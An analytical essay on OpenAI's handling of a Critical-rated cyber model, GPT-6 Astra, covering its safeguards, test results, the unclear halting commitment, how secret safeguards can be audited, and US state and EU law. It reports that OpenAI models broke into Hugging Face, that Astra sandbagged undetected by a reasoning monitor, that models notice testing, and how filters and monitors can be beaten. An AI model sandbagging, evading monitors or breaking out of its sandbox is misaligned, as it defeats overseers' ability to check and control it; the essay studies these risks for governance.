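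OpenAI's two-week pause in training is weak evidence of what the Critical level made it do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions the pause alongside a commitment in the framework to pause development at the Critical threshold. But OpenAI later explained that it had paused some training to harden its training systems after other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Neither of OpenAI's posts about the pause gives its dates, so it may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI tied them directly to the threshold.

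OpenAI also seems to have applied the threshold fairly cautiously. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes tests in which experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections, and 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

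The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have cited that result as a reason to keep Astra at High, since the definition of Critical requires attacks on hardened systems.

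### The safeguards and their results

OpenAI designed its safeguards to prevent malicious users from getting Astra's help with serious cyberattacks and to prevent Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The table compares the main safeguards with what OpenAI had written about them in its April 2025 framework.

| Safeguard for Astra | Reported result | Status in the 2025 framework |
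|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | Refused 91.5% of jailbreak prompts; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | Example for High |
| Classifiers that detect and block misuse | Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | Example for High |
| Advanced cyber help only for vetted users | Completed 92% of exploit-writing tasks with vetted access and 2.4% without | Example for High |
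| Training to stay within its authority | Never attacked decoy targets; GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests | Example for High |
| Monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions | Caught every attack on a decoy in one test, but missed most deliberate underperformance in another | Example for High |
| Isolated workloads and encrypted weights | Astra broke 10 of 22 components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | Required for High, without a stated strength |

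The refusal figures come from a test of the model without its classifiers. Attack programs generated the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to score poorly. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data, which is decent evidence that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. The error range for Astra is about 88% to 94%.

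OpenAI also ran a harder test in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, so the test accounts for how many attempts an attacker can make. Astra did better than earlier models, but OpenAI didn't specify how many attempts a Critical model must withstand.

OpenAI told the outside firms looking for jailbreaks which layer of the defences had blocked each attempt. Ordinary attackers don't get this information, so the firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is more reassuring. However, OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. One measured part of these searches used roughly 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and its attack programs had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules for the safeguards. OpenAI says it has added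 mitigations and is still testing them against new attacks.

The results on Astra's own behaviour are harder to interpret. In the decoy test, OpenAI gave the model very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead, which it never took. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also said that models may notice when they are being tested. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in about 9% of tasks, compared with under 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

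Astra is also better at hiding its intentions. OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch this behaviour reliably if Astra tried it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had little time for testing and didn't check whether Astra could actually evade it.

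This weakness matters less for obvious attacks. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy, a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning detected the attack every time. But OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use runs while Astra works, so Astra may complete a harmful action before the system stops it. For some API requests, the system can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

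OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these problems. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released the same day as Astra, lists its reduced ability to monitor the model among the most important facts about the launch. But the framework doesn't help a reader decide whether the problems should have delayed the release. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, and there was no published limit on missed detections to compare the results with.

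### Was there ever a Critical standard?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published requirements for models that reached its Critical level. The closest was a short passage in its 1 September post about the safeguards that models like Astra need. Those safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened critical systems, and must "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions that could cause serious harm. The passage specifies outcomes and covers attacks by both malicious people and the model itself. But its strictness depends on how "robustly" and "rapidly" are interpreted, and OpenAI published it four days after the large training run had restarted.

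OpenAI may have a fuller standard in its internal files. The safeguards chapter of the public system card summarizes a confidential Safeguards Report and leaves out details that might help attackers. An auditor with access to those files could check whether OpenAI had written down a Critical standard before it allowed more training.

Almost everything OpenAI did for Astra was already listed for High models, either as an example or as a requirement. Isolated workloads, divided networks and data encryption, for instance, are among the security practices that OpenAI "will require" at High. In August 2026 the company introduced stronger versions of them. Since the framework doesn't specify how strong these practices have to be at either level, a reader can't tell how the safeguards required at Critical differ from those required at High.

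OpenAI's later releases give some idea of the difference in practice. On 22 September it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the system card. It classed both as High and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, but Astra got additional monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tighter limits on who could use its cyber abilities.

However, the refusal rates don't distinguish the levels. GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, and the error ranges for Luna and Astra overlap. OpenAI notes that Luna's scores may be high partly because it refuses too much. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to giving its next Critical model the same protections as Astra.

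### Does a partial pause count as a halt?

On a strict reading, OpenAI didn't halt development as it had promised. On 7 August it believed that Astra might be Critical, and it hadn't published a Critical standard, but it continued some of the work. On 18 August it confirmed that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused.

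OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt hadn't started. The instruction applies to models at the Critical threshold, and the company didn't conclude that Astra had crossed it until 1 September, when it also considered the safeguards sufficient. This reading fits the wording, but it would let a developer avoid ever halting by saying that it "cannot rule out" a Critical capability until its safeguards were ready. It also fits poorly with the cautious practice that OpenAI cites in its compliance document, of treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold when that can't be ruled out.

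A better defence is that OpenAI had specified the controls it needed for one kind of work at a time. It had stricter controls for ordinary Astra work by 7 August and paused whatever didn't meet them. It was still deciding which controls its largest training runs needed, and it held those runs back until the requirements were in place. This is close to what the instruction requires, if specifying the controls internally counts. But outsiders can't check this defence. They don't know whether the controls were complete when OpenAI allowed work to continue under them, or whether OpenAI regarded them as a Critical standard or only as the best it could do that week.

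A complete halt would also have had a drawback, because OpenAI has to run Astra to find out whether its safeguards work. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, and described the smaller-scale training that continued in August as a way to study the model's behaviour and validate the safeguards. A sensible rule might forbid training meant to make a Critical model more capable, and permit other work under stated conditions. OpenAI may have been following a rule like that, but it published a different one. The partial pause looks like a reasonable response to the danger, but most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected a more complete halt.

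Journalists also understood the commitment differently. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, whereas Fortune described a commitment to pause development. The framework's word is "halt", which is stronger than "slow down", and neither outlet makes clear that the halt ends when OpenAI specifies the safeguards.

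When the framework came out in 2025, AI Lab Watch called even the High standard "super vague". The framework included several pages of example safeguards for High, but for Critical it had only one sentence about halting and a general requirement that safeguards be sufficient.

### What the undefined level achieved

The Critical level still affected what OpenAI did. The company told the public about Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, though the framework didn't require it to. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also voluntarily informed the US government of its plan to delay the release. A second Axios article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI hadn't announced an earlier release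 date, so it's hard to know how long the delay was.

OpenAI expanded at least one safeguard because it decided that Astra might be Critical. Before 7 August, its new monitoring rules covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which capable models used tools. After the decision, OpenAI extended them to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work covered, although the figure varied a lot between tasks.

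According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent customers from doing some legitimate work on finding and fixing security flaws. A company using the label only for publicity would have had little reason to limit its customers in this way.

These effects are difficult to separate from those of the Hugging Face break-in, which had already pushed OpenAI to tighten its security. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the incident, but that it had shown how urgent they were. The company would probably have taken some of the same steps without a Critical level. Even so, the threshold gave it a specific question to ask about Astra and a reason to announce the answer. OpenAI had defined the threshold clearly enough to prompt a warning, but hadn't defined what should happen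 next.

### The revision that hasn't appeared

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but it didn't give a date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

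OpenAI has since published parts of what a new framework might contain. In late September, it said it was working on a framework to "codify" its practices for making safety cases during training. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release. These posts explain the company's current approach much better than the Critical section of the existing framework does, but neither replaces the instruction to halt.

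As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical in September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under a version it had expected to replace before any model reached that level.

There is also some doubt about who is doing this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

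The framework also lacks a safeguards standard for Critical biological capability. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests for that level, so the company kept it at High. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that does better by holding a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts and expanding its list of possible safeguards. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI revises the framework, the company will again have to halt development until it specifies a standard, and it will again decide for itself what counts as halting.

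## Can safeguards stay secret and still be checked?

OpenAI kept its full Safeguards Report on Astra confidential, and developers have good reasons to withhold some facts about their safeguards. But most of those facts concern how a safeguard works, and to understand what a developer has promised, outsiders mainly need to know what the safeguard must achieve. An auditor can check the rest in private only if there is a definite standard to check it against.

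### Why developers keep details secret

An attacker who knows what sets off an alarm can avoid setting it off. Suppose a developer investigates every user who asks about dangerous pathogens more than three times a week. If the developer publishes that rule, an attacker can ask twice a week. Similarly, Anthropic's plan to plant fake model weights works only if intruders can't tell which files are fake.

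Filters have a further weakness, because anyone who obtains a copy can practise on it. A developer can make a filter much harder to beat by closing accounts after a few attempts. But an attacker with a copy could try thousands of wordings unnoticed on a home computer, then send the developer only one that works, so the limit on attempts would no longer help. A detailed description of the filter would give an attacker some of the same advantage, because they could use it to train an imitation.

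Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information too dangerous to publish widely.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic redacted parts of a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage its work, including details of how it trains models and filters their training data. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), publishing these details would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. That is a fair reason to withhold training methods but a weaker one to withhold safeguards, since the public is safer if a competitor copies a good jailbreak filter.

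### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protection. Designs leak when an enemy captures a machine or a clerk changes sides, and an army can replace a key much faster than a whole system. Publishing a design also lets friendly experts find its flaws.

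Much of the security around model weights can work even when attackers know about it. A rule that two employees must approve every copy still works if a thief has read it, as long as the thief can't get both employees' login keys. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the network slows thieves equally whether or not they know about it.

Filters and monitoring fit the principle badly. A good cipher has no known practical weakness for someone without the key, but every classifier makes mistakes, and knowing where they are helps an attacker. A classifier also has no short key to change, so if its weak points leak, the developer may have to retrain it.

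The principle is still useful for testing. A developer can keep a filter's design secret from the public but show all of it to testers, as OpenAI partly did when it let its attack programs see Astra's internal safeguard rules. Many employees know the design, so it could leak, and a leak matters less if the filter has already held up against testers who knew the design too. If it has only faced testers without that knowledge, nobody knows how much its strength depends on secrecy.

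### Which details can a developer publish?

The elements of a checkable requirement are mostly safe to publish:

| Detail | What an attacker could gain from it | Can the developer publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the safeguard must stop | A hint about who is out of scope | Usually |
| Result it must achieve | Very little | Usually |
| Evidence required | Little from the method, more from the test questions | The method, but not the questions |
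| Who judges, and by when | Almost nothing | Yes |
| General design, such as "classifiers plus later monitoring" | A little, though probing would reveal much of it | Usually |
| Configurations, such as a filter's exact cut-off | How close to the line it is safe to go | Rarely |
| Detection rules | What to avoid | Rarely |
| Known gaps | A way in | After fixing them |

Naming the attackers that safeguards are meant to stop has a small drawback, because other attackers learn that the developer doesn't claim to stop them. But Anthropic published a list of the attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard excludes, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to have learned much from it. Developers also already publish the general design of their safeguards. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty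 among Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical weapons.

Deciding whether to publish test results is harder than deciding whether to publish requirements. If a developer reveals that testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, an attacker learns roughly how much work to plan for. But the figure might also deter some attackers. OpenAI thought it was safe to publish the share of jailbreak prompts that Astra refused.

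The main question about known gaps is when to publish them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors tested and rated its models. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

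If Anthropic had disclosed this gap in March 2026, it would have shown people a way around its filters. By August it had closed the gap and could describe it in full. A search of the affected conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. The disclosure also helped outsiders judge Anthropic's earlier claims, because the company now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from its original rating of "very low".

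Secrecy therefore explains little of the vague wording in safety frameworks. OpenAI could replace "sufficiently minimize" with the number of hours its safeguards must withstand expert attack, without revealing how its filters work. A company could also promise that ten hired attackers will fail to copy the model's weights in 60 days, without disclosing any specific security measure.

### Redacted reports and confidential annexes

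A developer can publish a report with the sensitive passages blacked out. Anthropic's current policy lets it redact its Risk Reports for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, which in many cases will be "very high-level".

When redactions are marked, readers can see which claims depend on hidden evidence, but they can't check whether the stated reasons are true. Anthropic therefore asks outside reviewers to comment on its redactions. The reviewers consider how much the company has removed, whether they agree with its reasons, whether it has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with the report.

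METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applies these criteria to five redactions in a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had justified four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four passages contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic had justified the fifth on public safety grounds, and METR thought it should also have cited "operational security". METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself. Readers with only the public version couldn't have made any of these small corrections.

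The August report raised a more serious question about whether Anthropic had redacted too much. Anthropic had an instance of its model Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model's published comments include an objection that Anthropic had redacted the whole of one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour, and a suggestion to publish a more abstract account. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but an outside reviewer with the same access could determine whether the objection was justified.

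Another option is a confidential annex that only a regulator sees. The public text might promise that a filter will meet "the pass mark in Annex B", and the annex would contain the number, the test questions and the detection rules. A company can choose its reviewer but not its regulator, and a regulator may have the power to punish a breach. But the regulator needs staff who can understand the annex, and the secrets could also leak from the regulator. Laws now set some rules on what companies can redact and what they must hand over.

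A developer could also rewrite a secret annex after failing a test. To rule this out, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single letter. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document's contents, but an auditor who later reads the annex can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

### Four levels of assurance

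Auditors differ greatly in how much they see, so calling a safeguard "independently audited" can be as vague as calling it "robust". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Versions of a model with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Basic safeguard failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
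| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals; unredacted safety cases; incident and decision records; staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked tests and departures from policy in the areas they sample | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
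| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new ways of cheating |

Auditors could check the rule that two employees must approve every copy of the weights more thoroughly at each higher level. At AAL-1, they would probably read the rule and accept the company's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, they could interview the staff and check a sample of approvals. At AAL-3, they could watch approvals as they happen, and at AAL-4, they would also look for signs that someone had forged the records or tampered with the machines that store them.

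The gap in Anthropic's contractor platforms is a good test of these levels. An AAL-1 audit of a public Claude model would probably have found the filters working, because the problem was on a different system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for checking the most visible product and assuming the rest are similar. AAL-2 auditors might have found the gap if they had happened to sample the contractor platforms, but not from the safeguard logs, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. At AAL-3, the platforms would have been in scope from the start.

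In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible but could be in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so these contributors have some interest in a larger role for auditors.

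Auditors can examine a company's secrets without taking copies away, by working at its offices or on devices it monitors, under contracts that penalise leaks. But anyone who holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

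Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company does so without an adequate reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. They also worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, since an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

### What outside reviewers have seen and concluded

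METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best-documented examples of this kind of checking. Anthropic (2025) described the first review, from October 2025, as a pilot for "a potential future accountability process".

For that review, METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. It interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on, but METR couldn't publish the answers. METR found the redactions reasonable and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was low.

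The process also improved the public report. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised some of the hidden evidence that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones, while the final version contained three significant and nine minor ones.

In March 2026, METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting arguments weak. When METR asked questions, Anthropic disclosed facts that weren't in its report. For example, it said its automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. A human check of those environments largely reassured METR. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

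METR's next review was more critical. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR, which had no financial stake in the conclusion, accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. But it said publicly that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

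These reviews seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR saw much more than the public did, but it relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to tell it. The reviews also mostly concern the models' behaviour and abilities, not safeguards against misuse. In October and November, METR published reviews of the August Risk Report's sections on misalignment and automated research. Its list of publications has no review of the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic described the contractor gap.

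METR has tested some secret safeguards more directly. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same with OpenAI's system. METR reported new vulnerabilities in both cases. These tests provide stronger evidence than a document review because the testers tried to beat the safeguards and succeeded.

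Companies still control much of the process. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participating developer could redact or anonymise its non-public information, or withdraw partway through. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions would keep a reader from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust hadn't yet done so. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a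 financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

### Auditors need a definite standard

Even a reviewer with full access can't confirm compliance if the standard is vague. METR objected in March that Anthropic had never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. More access wouldn't have supplied that criterion. METR could give a valuable expert opinion on whether the risk was "very low", but another competent reviewer with the same documents might disagree.

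Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed enough criteria for auditing frontier AI. They want auditors to check companies against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Where those sources require only "appropriate" or "sufficient" safeguards, the auditor has to decide which safeguards qualify.

Whether a standard is precise therefore matters more to an auditor than whether it is public:

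| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Anyone with the relevant facts can check it | An auditor can give only an opinion |
| **Secret** | An auditor can check it and publish the result | An auditor can give only an opinion, and the public can't see why |

A developer's internal manual might require a filter to stop at least 995 of 1,000 attacks in a sealed test, and an investigator to look at every serious alert within 20 minutes. An auditor could run the attacks, time the investigators and announce that the developer had met its standard on 3 June. The public would then know that the developer had passed, without learning either number. If the manual instead required "robust" filtering and a "prompt" response, the auditor could run the same tests and still not know whether the developer had passed.

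OpenAI may already have standards like this in its unpublished efficacy thresholds. If they are as definite as its framework implies, an auditor could confirm that Astra's safeguards met them. Anthropic's public promise to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections is harder to audit as a whole, because one safeguard might get stronger while another gets weaker.

A secret standard can be too easy to meet, and the developer can weaken it without telling anyone. An auditor could report whether the standard had changed since the last audit and whether it seemed demanding enough, although the second is a matter of opinion. A better solution is for the developer to publish what kind of attacker the safeguards must withstand and what result they must achieve, so that critics can argue about whether those requirements are strict enough. Only the configurations and detection rules would then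 stay secret, and the auditor would check those.

The auditor's finding also needs an expiry condition, since a developer can change a filter's cut-off in minutes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certificate state which model version and safety settings it covers, and that it lapse or be reviewed again if either changes significantly.

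## How much detail about safeguards do laws require?

US state laws let each AI developer choose its own safeguards but require it to publish and follow a description of them. The European Union's code of practice goes further on security by listing measures that a developer must adopt or match. Neither approach sets a pass mark for safeguards against misuse.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its framework requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. Five of them bear directly on safeguards:

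- incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
- applying mitigations, based on the company's assessments of dangerous capabilities
- reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess how well the mitigations work
- securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders or outsiders

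The word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. A company could write, "We apply mitigations appropriate to the risk, review their adequacy before each launch, and secure our weights using practices informed by industry standards." That sentence arguably covers four of the five topics, but it doesn't commit the company to a classifier, an encryption method or a level of security. SB 53 doesn't require any of these either, because it sets no minimum safeguard.

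The phrase "unreleased model weights" is also ambiguous. It could mean the weights of a model the company hasn't launched, or weights it hasn't published for download. On the first reading, a company could leave out how it secures the weights of a model that millions of people already use through its website. The second reading makes more sense, since a thief would gain just as much from those weights as from the weights of an unlaunched model.

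California's legislature meant SB 53 to work mainly through disclosure. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it gives the aim as "more transparency" and adds that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Lawmakers removed independent safety audits from SB 53 before passing it, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

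The most important words are "comply with", because they now make it illegal for a developer to ignore its own framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is an early test of this duty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

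A developer can still weaken its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't set a standard for what counts as a good justification.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. But the section doesn't require them to show the full text to anyone, so California has no equivalent of a confidential annex that a regulator checks.

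The state receives summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps it took to follow its framework. A summary could include the test results for each safeguard, but the law doesn't require that much detail.

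Developers don't always have to report a safeguard's failure. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI didn't have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. California's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

### New York and Illinois

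New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, that version would have required developers to implement safeguards and let state officials read their unredacted safety protocols on request. It would also have banned deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

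Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then dropped the ban and the general duty to have safeguards, rather than specifying the safeguards, and replaced the text with one modelled on California's. Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

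*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats the two states' framework requirements as having the same language. But the amended New York bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), differs in a small but potentially important way, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics.

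The phrase "in detail" is also vague, but the state can enforce it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, if a developer fails to publish "a compliant document" or doesn't follow its own framework. A developer might therefore break the law by publishing a framework with almost no detail, even if it kept every promise in it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the act, and these could explain how much detail is enough. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks, but these powers don't appear to include setting minimum safeguards.

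Illinois's act, signed by the governor in July, copies California's ten topics and the word "approaches", but also requires an auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as going a significant step further than the other two states' laws. The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

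The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, can't have a financial interest in the company, and must be paid the same whatever it finds. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, so the auditor may see more than the government does.

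The audit tests companies against what *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls "their own standards". If a company promises only "appropriate" security, an auditor can therefore give only an opinion on whether it kept that promise. But the audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, so a good auditor could at least reveal whether the company has a more definite standard that it hasn't published.

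In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal that Congress codify the three states' approach in federal law. Such a law would also have no minimum safeguard unless Congress added one.

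### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. Even following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

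The safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold. The wording below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Signatories must implement deployment safeguards that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and attempts to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The requirement lists eight examples of such safeguards, including input and output filters, refusal training and restricting access to vetted users.

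The Code's definition of "appropriate" adds little detail. It covers whatever is suitable and necessary to reduce the risk, whether that is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what the providers of these models accept as best, so companies partly set their own standard. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". Signatories must also test their safeguards under attack, but any failure rate is allowed if they can justify the remaining risk as acceptable.

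The drafters had considered including key performance indicators, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) left them out, said not to expect them in the final version, and made the reporting commitments sharper instead.

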